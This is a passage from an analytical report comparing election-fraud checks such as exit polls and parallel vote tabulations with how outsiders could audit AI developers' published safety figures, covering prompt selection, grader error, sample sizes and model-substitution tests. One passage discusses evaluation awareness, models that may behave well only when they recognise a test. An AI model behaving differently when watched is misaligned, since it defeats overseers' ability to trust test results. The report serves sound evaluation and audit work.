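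A PVT would also include any ballots added by multiple voting or ballot stuffing. An exit poll can't pick up stuffed ballots, because no voter leaves the polling station to be interviewed, and a person who votes several times probably avoids the interviewer. If extra ballots for Georgian Dream explained the whole gap between Edison's exit poll and the official result, they would make up about 22 percent of all ballots, or roughly 450,000. Genuine turnout would then have been about 46 percent instead of the official 59, a sharp fall from 2020. ISFED recorded 12 cases of actual or attempted multiple voting, but said restrictions had prevented observers from checking how staff verified voters' identities. Extra ballots may explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

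The election commission cited an audit by an American company, Pro V&V, as evidence that there had been no multiple voting. Agenda.ge's *Georgia's election body* (2024) reports the commission's claim that the audit had found "zero" duplication. A search for duplicate records can show that nobody used the same identity twice, but it wouldn't reveal a person who voted once with their own identity card and again with somebody else's. ISFED had reported that people were taking voters' cards before the election.

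Unequal refusal rates could produce a gap between an exit poll and the official count without any fraud. Georgian Dream's supporters may have distrusted a poll for an opposition channel, if they knew or guessed who was paying for it. The agreement between the two pollsters does little to rule this out, because both worked for opposition channels and could have met the same refusals. GORBI, which had a pro-government sponsor, put Georgian Dream's share 2 points above the official result.

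These causes can also combine. The same intimidation could distort both the vote and the poll, because a voter under pressure is likely to hurry past an interviewer when a party coordinator is watching.

Comparing the exit polls with the count at each station would help to separate the explanations, particularly where ISFED also had observers. If the gap between poll and count was just as large at stations where observers saw secret voting and nobody tracking voters outside, unequal refusal would be the most likely cause. If the gap was small at those stations and large at stations with coordinators outside, pressure or extra ballots would be more likely. Analysts would also have to compare refusal rates at the two kinds of station, because coordinators can frighten people out of answering.

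Exit polls can also help detect extra ballots. An interviewer who approaches every fifth voter has to count everyone who comes out, and if 500 people left a station that reported 650 ballots, the difference needs explaining. This count would reveal ballot stuffing but not repeat voting. To find people who voted under other names, investigators could draw a random sample from the list of those marked as having voted and ask them whether they did.

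Investigators could look for pressure by interviewing a random sample of registered voters in confidence, well away from the polling station, and asking whether anyone had threatened them, paid them or taken their identity card. At the next election, pollsters could test the effect of sponsorship by randomly assigning interviewers to name different sponsors, or none.

### Exit polls built for verification

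The American and Georgian exit polls had to produce a national or state estimate within hours, so they were poorly suited to checking any particular count. In 2004, Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International had about 78 respondents per precinct. They estimated that the resulting sampling error in the candidates' margin averaged 10.3 points, and warned that comparisons with the official count of a single precinct were "not very useful".

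A verification exit poll concentrates its interviews on fewer places. Penn Today (2006) describes how Freeman and Ken Warren, of St. Louis University, planned one for the midterm elections that November in precincts that might be vulnerable to fraud. Suppose such a poll approaches all 800 voters at a precinct and 600 answer. In a tied race, response rates of 79 percent among one candidate's voters and 71 percent among the other's would create a false lead of 5.3 points. If officials switched a tenth of all votes from one candidate to the other, the official margin would shift by 20 points, far more than the difference in response rates could explain. The poll could therefore detect gross local fraud, including a false count that would also have appeared in a PVT.

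Exit polls can be biased even when pollsters approach every voter. In 2004, the average error in precincts where they did so was 3.9 points. Pollsters can correct for some of this bias by also polling similar precincts where the count is beyond reasonable doubt, for example because observers from all sides watched a hand count. Freeman proposed a comparison of this kind in 2004. If the poll overstates a candidate's margin by 6 points in the trusted precincts and by 14 in the suspect ones, 8 points remain unexplained. The comparison works only if the ratio between the two sides' response rates is the same in both groups of precincts, and intimidation in the suspect group could change that ratio.

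It also takes many precincts. In 2004 the within-precinct errors had a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Removing sampling error of about 10.3 points would still leave roughly 15, because these components add as squares. With 50 suspect and 50 trusted precincts, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is:

15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 3.0 points

By the same power calculation as for a PVT, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8.4-point difference in the margin, equivalent to switching about 4 percent of the votes in the suspect precincts. Better-trained interviewers and shorter questionnaires might reduce the spread and let the poll detect smaller frauds.

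An exit poll also remains possible where officials make a PVT impossible by barring observers from the count. Where both are possible, they can support each other. In Georgia's 2003 election, Freeman notes, an exit poll sponsored by international foundations put the main opposition party first, as ISFED's PVT did. Voters' refusals to answer can bias only the exit poll, and false station counts can bias only the PVT, so neither problem could have wrongly put the opposition first in both.

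Exit polls can check the count only if pollsters publish the results before adjusting them to the official count. According to Freeman, German pollsters do this and keep the original figures available alongside every later correction.

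## The safety figures that AI developers publish

A developer's safety figure looks much like an election result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.) Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of +0.10 percent in text safety from its predecessor, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

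An election commission can't choose its voters, but a developer makes nearly every choice behind its own figure, starting with the questions.

### Choosing the prompts

OpenAI's main test set, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, because models had started to score near the maximum on an easier set. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

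Choosing prompts that earlier models failed also biases comparisons against those models. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each independently fails a random 10 percent of 10,000 prompts. If the developer builds its test from the 1,000 prompts that the older model failed, the older model will score zero and the newer one about 90 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in one of Astra's jailbreak tests, attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would jailbreak past GPT models, so OpenAI expected those past models to score badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps to show whether Astra had only learned to resist attackers it was trained against. If OpenAI built the cybersecurity tests in a similar way, part of the gap between 91.5 and 59 percent comes from the choice of prompts.

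Developers also change their tests between releases. Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories for GPT-5.6, and by the time of Astra it had dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models were passing nearly everything. These changes are sensible, since a test that every model passes can't show which is safer, but they make it hard to follow a rate over time. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different system cards.

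### Which model answered

The name of a model doesn't fully identify what a developer tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The earlier Fable 5's safeguards passed queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the answer a user received might not have come from Fable 5.

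OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks without its system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that scan conversations and block unsafe answers. The scores therefore measure the model alone, and ChatGPT users should see fewer unsafe answers than the same prompts produce in the test.

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on which configuration is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers outside tests of several variants of one OpenAI model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gave them a set of requests for help in evading screening. An early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely refused these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them all from the start. A published refusal rate for "GPT-6.2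 Astra" on this test could therefore have been close to zero or 100 percent, depending on which variant was tested and when.

### Grading and averaging

OpenAI says on its evaluations hub that it uses an autograder, which scores the model's outputs automatically. The main metric for GPT-5.6 was whether the output broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI replaced this with the "safe completion rate" for Astra, which also covers the model's actions.

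A model could get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything, so developers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Improving one score can worsen the other. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

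The scoring rule can change a figure enormously. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives an attacker a budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withholds unsafe help every time. If a model resists 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, its success rate against 100 of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent

A developer could truthfully publish either 99 or 37 percent for this model.

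Averaging across categories can reverse a comparison. The table shows OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Production Benchmarks, converted to percentages. The last two rows are simple averages of those scores.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Extremism | 92.5 | 96.2 |
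| Hate | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Sexual content | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8 | 97.3 |
| Average of all eight | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Average without gore | 95.0 | 96.2 |

The two models' averages are nearly equal when gore is included, but Sol leads by more than a point when it is excluded. Neither average is the correct one, because no rule sets how much weight a gory description should have relative to advice on extremism. In an election, the law establishes before anyone votes that each vote counts once.

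An average can also hide a large change in one category. If a test gives equal weight to 16 policy areas, a one-point fall in the overall rate could come from a 16-point fall in a single area. In a milder case, Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a harmless response rate slightly lower than the previous model's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

### How many prompts

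OpenAI's table of Production Benchmarks for GPT-5.6 has no prompt counts or margins of error, but the scores give some of the counts away. The table covers seven models, whose scores on gore are 0.800, 0.877, 0.831, 0.800, 0.708, 0.600 and 0.585. If the grader marked each prompt once as a pass or a fail, the smallest test that could produce all seven scores has 65 prompts. Sol would have passed 46 of them:

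46 / 65 = 0.708

A multiple of 65, such as 130, would also fit. By the same reasoning, the extremism scores fit a test of 53 prompts, and the scores for nonviolent illicit behaviour fit a test of about 300.

With 65 prompts, the margin of error on Sol's gore score is about 11 points, if we treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger set of similar ones. Sol passed six fewer prompts than GPT-5.5, a difference of only 1.2 standard errors. The two smaller models in the same release, Terra and Luna, passed 13 and 14 fewer than GPT-5.5, both differences of more than 2.5 standard errors. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to their predecessors except on gore. The evidence for that exception is good for Terra and Luna but weak for Sol. Comparing the models' answers prompt by prompt might show whether Sol is worse than GPT-5.5 on gore, but that requires the results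 for each prompt.

Readers could also estimate the size of a test from a published margin of error. For example, a safe-answer rate of 95 percent, plus or minus 0.7 points, would correspond to about 3,700 independent responses. If the developer had translated the same requests into several languages, the responses would form clusters, like the ballots at a polling station, and a margin calculated without accounting for the clustering would be too small.

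Google's +0.10 percent is harder to interpret than OpenAI's scores because Google reports its scores as absolute changes from the previous model. The same entry could mean a change from 99.0 to 99.1 percent or from 80.0 to 80.1. The results come from automated tests during development, separate from human evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A change of 0.10 points is one prompt in a thousand. If both models answered about 95 percent of prompts safely, each would have to answer roughly 365,000 prompts before a difference that small reached 1.96 standard errors. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt could reduce that number considerably, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the change is more than noise without knowing the size of the test.

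### Rates on a test and rates in real use

The prevalence of unsafe answers is the share of real interactions that contain one. It depends on both how often people make dangerous requests and how the model responds, so a rate from a deliberately difficult test can't measure it.

OpenAI used a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its policies. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the final reply from each and had Sol write a new one. An automatic grader then checked the new replies for violations. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy.

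For sexual content, the same system card gives both kinds of figure, and they moved in opposite directions. Sol scored 0.4 points better than GPT-5.5 on the Production Benchmarks, but in the simulation it produced disallowed sexual content in 0.07 percent of turns, up from 0.05 percent for GPT-5.5. Sol failed 5.2 percent of the benchmark prompts, roughly 75 times the rate that the simulation forecast for real use.

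OpenAI found two statistically significant changes, the increase in sexual content and a fall in disallowed responses on mental health from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. It used a significance level of 10 percent and made no correction for testing many categories, so with ten categories about one would appear significant by chance alone. Detecting changes in rare events also requires a large sample. A rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent needs at least about 80,000 turns from each model to be significant at that level.

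When violations are this rare, even a very accurate grader can distort the estimate. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 20,000 would produce 5 of the 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It also compared simulated GPT-5.5 replies with the model's real ones, and the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. That is reassuring about the simulation, but if the same grader labelled both sets of replies, the comparison would largely miss its mistakes because they would appear in both.

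OpenAI sampled conversations uniformly at random, but only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or other media. People who opt out may use ChatGPT differently. If the excluded conversations made up a fifth of the total and broke the harassment policy three times as often, the overall prevalence would be about 12 per 100,000.

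A prevalence figure also needs a unit. If violations were spread evenly over conversations of ten turns each, 8.6 per 100,000 turns would mean about 86 per 100,000 conversations. Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent for Fable 5 is a rate per session. It measures how often the safeguards activated, including on some harmless requests, and does not estimate how often the model did harm.

### The comparison with an election, item by item

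Each part of a PVT, from the list of polling stations to the comparison of totals, has a counterpart in a safety test.

| In an election | In a safety test | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| List of polling stations | List of prompts | Observers get the station list; outsiders don't get the full prompt list |
| Ballot | Model's output | Officials count ballots in front of observers; most test outputs stay with the developer |
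| Count announced at a station | Grade given to an output | Observers write down the count; the grade stays with the developer |
| National total | Published rate | Both are public |

Ballots are fixed once voting ends, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a test that runs each prompt once records only one of the possible answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in 20, a single run has a 95 percent chance of recording a safe answer, yet about 50 of every 1,000 users who send that prompt will get a harmful one.

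Without a list of prompts, outsiders can't draw a sample or check whether the published rate covers the whole list. In Sogod in 1986, people could see that returns from 58 precincts were too many because the commission had authorised 55. Most safety tests have no public number to compare with. Developers have a reason for secrecy that election commissions lack, since training a model on published prompts would ruin the test.

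A safety test also has no rival party observing the grading. At Kenyan polling stations in 2013, the losing coalition's agents usually signed the results, and their signatures were valuable because they had reason to object. Nobody with an interest in a lower score approves OpenAI's grades. SecureBio came closest to that role. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the public did, and its findings led OpenAI to change the model. But SecureBio ran its own tests on variants that OpenAI supplied, so it did not observe the grading behind OpenAI's figures.

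The comparison with elections is weakest in the population being sampled. An electorate exists before the election, and a candidate's share of its votes has a true value that a PVT can estimate. There is no comparable population of harmful requests that a model might receive. When a developer runs every prompt on its list, the published rate has no sampling error for that list, but it may be a poor guide to any other set of requests. An independent sample from the list could check the developer's calculation, but not whether the list was well chosen.

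Models may also recognise a test, which developers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently during it. Election officials can similarly cheat only where there is no observer, but a PVT can expose them if its estimate differs from the official total. Every prompt in a safety test is observed, so the test offers no such comparison to expose a model that behaves well only when tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on alignment tests therefore mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion goes too far, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but the scores alone can't rule it out. In a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed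 failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

### How much developers disclose

Complaints about disclosure used to concern information that developers had not published at all. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the six-page model card for an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, "meager". He also objected that it came out late and lacked important safety results, such as those from red teaming. This was one expert's verdict on one card, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

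Some newer documents are far longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has at least 79 pages and explains how the company sampled conversations, which statistical test it used and what its simulation leaves out. But it does not give the number of prompts beside each benchmark score, a basic fact that readers need to judge the scores. The card for GPT-6 Astra is better in one respect, because it gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the jailbreak test that uses a fixed set of prompts.

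Extra detail in one release is also of limited use if the method changes before the next. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast the model's rates of disallowed content, and by July 2026 it had real conversations that could have provided a rare check on that forecast. But it had changed its simulation so much by then that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It has said it will prioritize making such comparisons possible in future system cards.

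## Drawing an independent sample of an AI developer's results

Outsiders can check an AI developer's safety figure by sampling the transcripts behind it, the answers the developer's public service gives now, or users' conversations with the model. A gap between the sample's result and the published figure means something different in each case.

### Regrading the developer's transcripts

Auditors come closest to a parallel vote tabulation when they regrade a random sample of the developer's own transcripts. The sampling frame is a complete list of the prompts, answers and verdicts in the test. The auditors pick items from it with their own random numbers, so the developer can't steer them towards its best answers.

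Sampling helps outside checkers because reading a model's answers is slow. They don't need it to check the addition, since a computer can add up a million verdicts in a moment. Regrading a sample of answers goes further than a parallel vote tabulation, which copies the officials' counts. It resembles recounting the ballots at randomly chosen stations, and it can reveal false verdicts as well as a false total.

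The auditors should grade each answer before they see the developer's verdict, then compare the two. Differences in prompt difficulty cancel out because both verdicts concern the same answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a similar pairing when two models answer the same questions.

Suppose a developer reports that 95 percent of answers were harmless, and the auditors regrade 300 of the answers it marked harmless. If they find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that the developer wrongly passed fewer than 1 percent of all the answers it marked harmless. The published rate is then too high by less than one percentage point.

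Two graders can also disagree because one follows stricter rules than the other. To check a published figure, auditors have to apply the developer's rules first. They can then grade the same answers by their own rules and report that result separately.

Regrading tests whether the developer applied its rules correctly to the transcripts on the list. It can't show that the list is complete, that the prompts were well chosen, or that the public gets the same model. A developer that ran the test five times and handed over only the best run could still pass.

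NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, accepts checking a company's claims as an audit in itself. It also warns that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. But outside auditors can have conflicts of interest too, so readers need to know who chose them, who paid them and what the developer let them see.

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed such details. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were selected and paid. Many of the reports came from the developers. Reporting may have improved since.

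### Sending fresh prompts to the public service

Auditors can also write new prompts and send them to the model as ordinary customers. They don't need the developer's transcripts, and they test the system that people use. But the results are new, so a difference from the published figure doesn't show that the developer miscalculated. The auditors' prompts may be harder, or the developer may have updated the model. The service may also use different settings, such as another system prompt or safeguards that the developer switched off for its test.

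The choice of prompts can greatly affect the results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

With some help from the developer, auditors can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the developer publishes a rate of 95 percent harmless answers, and the auditors get 90 percent with fresh prompts on the public service. They then send a random sample of the developer's original prompts to the same service. If the rate rises to 95 percent, the fresh prompts were probably harder. If it stays at 90 percent, the service probably behaves differently from the system the developer tested. The auditors can then ask for a rerun with the safeguards or the system prompt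 changed.

A dishonest company could also recognise the auditors and treat them better than other customers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore aims for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. This is difficult in a safety audit, because hundreds of requests for dangerous help from one account would stand out. Auditors could make them less conspicuous by spreading them over many accounts and mixing them with harmless questions.

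### Collecting conversations from users

Donated conversations contain real user requests and the service's answers under its usual settings and safeguards. But users decide what to donate, just as voters decide whether to answer an exit poll.

Imagine that one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation. If users donate 5 percent of those conversations and 1 percent of the others, the rate among the donations is:

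0.001 × 0.05 / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.5 percent

That is five times the true rate. The estimate can also be too low. People who asked for harmful help and got it may prefer not to share those conversations, and if they donate only 0.2 percent of them, the estimated rate falls to 0.02 percent. When violations are rare, the estimate is off by a factor of roughly the ratio of the two donation rates.

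Auditors could instead invite a random sample of users to share everything they write for a month. They would then at least know how many refused. But even a 98 percent completion rate, which is excellent for a PVT, would leave the worst-case bounds two percentage points apart. That gap is twenty times the rate in this example.

Donated conversations are better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens. One authentic conversation is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard never fails. Users can edit what they donate, so auditors would have to check the text against the developer's logs or reproduce the failure themselves. Donated conversations can also supply realistic prompts for auditing the public service.

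### How many trials a rare violation needs

If auditors run 3,000 independent trials and find no violations, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of calculation to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Finding no violations in 299 prompts rules out a violation rate of 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. But finding none in 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, hardly distinguishes a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because that result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. With 3,000 prompts, the ratio falls to about 0.22.

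Checking a published rate that isn't zero takes more trials. Suppose a developer reports 0.1 percent and the auditors want an 80 percent chance of noticing if the true rate is 0.2. With p₀ for the published rate and p₁ for the rate they want to detect, they need:

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 10,000

In 10,000 trials, the auditors would expect about 10 violations at the published rate and 20 at the higher one. The table gives the corresponding numbers for other rates. The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy.

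| Published violation rate | Clean trials needed to show that the true rate is no higher | Trials needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | about 185 |
| 1 percent | 299 | about 980 |
| 0.1 percent | about 3,000 | about 10,000 |
| 8.6 per 100,000 | about 35,000 | about 115,000 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the published rate is exact, which is reasonable when auditors sample from the developer's own list of transcripts. If the developer estimated its 0.1 percent from a sample, the developer and the auditors each need about 23,500 trials to distinguish that rate from 0.2 percent.

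Some violations appear only when many people send the same prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave harmful help at least once on 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

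An automatic grader judged these answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a very low error rate can distort the results. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model were perfectly safe. The grader was evidently more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because one false alarm in every 50,000 answers would already account for Olmo's 17.9 percent. Grader error is therefore unlikely to explain Llama's 74 percent, unless the grader did much worse on Llama's answers.

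Angell and colleagues also estimated such small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. With 500 answers, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

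### Prompts that resemble one another

The calculations above assume independent trials, but test builders often write a few hundred prompts and then reword or translate each one into many variants. A model that refuses one variant will often refuse the others, so each group of variants is a cluster.

Suppose 10,000 trials consist of 500 prompts with 20 variants each. The within-group correlation is 0 if variants behave like unrelated prompts and 1 if all variants of a prompt get the same result. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of trials is:

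10,000 / [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3] ≈ 1,500

If the auditors find no violations, the upper bound is about 0.2 percent instead of the 0.03 percent that 10,000 independent trials would give. More variants would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of them would give 500 prompts no more statistical precision than about 1,670 independent trials.

Correlations of this size do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers per prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. For a test of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, Miller reports a correct standard error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 if the 2,500 translated questions had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of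 the same question. Safety prompts may behave differently, so auditors should measure the correlation in their own data.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the usual clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, which makes results look more precise than they are, and that the test sets it studies often draw on only two to ten sources. A safety test with thousands of prompts from five writers could have the same problem.

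### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it catches. If a grader catches every violation but also flags 1 percent of harmless answers, a true violation rate of 0.1 percent becomes:

observed rate = 1 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.011, or 1.1 percent

About ten of every eleven flagged answers are then harmless. If auditors know both properties of the grader, they can reverse the calculation with a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it in a form equivalent to this:

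true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.01099 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), which gives 0.1 percent again.

In practice, auditors have to estimate the grader's error rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the auditors grade 10,000 answers automatically and estimate the false-positive rate from 1,000 answers that people have found harmless. The paper's variance formula then gives a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points on the corrected rate, seven times the true rate. Nearly all of that margin comes from the 1,000 labelled answers, so grading more answers automatically would barely reduce it.

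For rare violations, it is better to have people read every answer that the grader flags. In this example, the grader flags about 110 of the 10,000 answers, and about 10 of those are real violations. Reading them removes the false positives but doesn't find the violations that the grader missed. To find those, people would also have to read a sample of the answers it passed. Even if they read 3,000 and all were harmless, the rate of missed violations among the passed answers could still be 0.1 percent.

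Graders can be much worse than the one in this example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen combination of graders passed 16.4 percent of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. With those error rates, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 38 percent of the time, and a model with a true violation rate of 10 percent would appear to fail 42 percent of the time. Jailbreak attempts often produce encoded or fictional answers, which people also find hard to judge. The benchmark's designers warn against treating its absolute rates as precise and instead compare each system with a fixed reference, so some of the error cancels out.

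The error cancels fully only if the grader makes the same mistakes on every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a grader whose accuracy differed between models. Fiedler measured a grader's quality by adding the share of positives and the share of negatives it judges correctly, then subtracting 1, so that 0 means no better than guessing. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one model's correction to both could reverse the models' ranking with high apparent confidence. Auditors should therefore measure the grader's errors on answers from the model they are auditing.

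Regrading an answer with the same grader adds little independent evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings of an answer by the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Auditors who regrade a developer's transcripts with the developer's own grader will therefore miss many of the grader's errors.

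### Testing which model a service runs

Auditors who send new prompts to a service also need to know whether it runs the model that the published figure describes. Researchers have mostly studied this for companies that resell access to other developers' models, because a reseller can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. The resold models' measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official service's and sometimes nearly double it. Zhang and colleagues caution that different behaviour alone doesn't prove that a reseller substituted another model. But a safety audit run through such a reseller may be measuring the wrong system.

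An early statistical test came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected answers to the same prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, about ten per prompt from each. They then measured how similar two answers were by counting the positions at which the text matched, and combined the average similarities:

distance = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

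If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To measure how much it could vary by chance, Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation with two sets from the trusted copy. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent to detect changes such as compression of the model's weights. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

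The rank-based test of 2025 requires only one answer per prompt from the service. According to *DiFR* (2025), auditors typically generate 100 answers with their own copy of the model and rank the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

Newer tests need less data or detect subtler changes. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because different models have different favourites. They asked a service five such questions, 50 times each. For the four models on which they varied the number of requests, this gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost less than 5 cents per audit. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, look at which software tools a model calls. Their test detected the substitution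 of one model for another in all 630 pairs they tried.

A reseller that substitutes another model for only a tenth of requests is harder to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, then count the answers that remain surprising after adjusting for the service's settings. With 200 requests, their test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Adapted versions of the 2024 and 2025 tests never detected the substitution when Mei and colleagues tried them on short answers. But on longer answers, the new test almost never detected the substitute when it was one version of the previous model in the same family. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading commercial models.

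All of these tests can mistake a change of settings for a change of model. Wang and colleagues report false alarms in 7 percent of cases when a provider adds its own system prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, tried six existing tests, including AgentProv, on a service that ran the right model in nine legitimate configurations. Each test gave a false alarm in at least one configuration. Larger audits can produce more false alarms because they more reliably detect small differences caused by legitimate settings. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-alarm rate of one group of their own measurements from 23.7 to 37.0 percent.

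Their remedy is to collect reference answers from every configuration that the provider is allowed to use. The test rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. This kept false alarms within the 5 percent limit in every setting they examined.

For a closed model, however, both Miao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues take their reference answers from the developer's own service. This works for catching a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the developer's service runs the model that was tested to get the safety figure. If the developer had replaced the model, the auditors would be comparing the replacement with itself.

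Auditors need reference answers from the system that the developer tested. Those with access before release could record its responses to a few hundred questions and repeat the questions on the public service after launch. They could then keep repeating the questions to check whether the model had changed since. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a low-cost test for such changes.

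A difference wouldn't show what caused it, and a new system prompt could produce one even if the model hadn't changed. That would be a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know whether a reseller supplied the right model. But it would matter to someone checking a safety figure, because a system prompt can change the rate of harmless answers by several percentage points, as it did with Fable 5.1.

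## What agreement and disagreement show about an AI developer's figure

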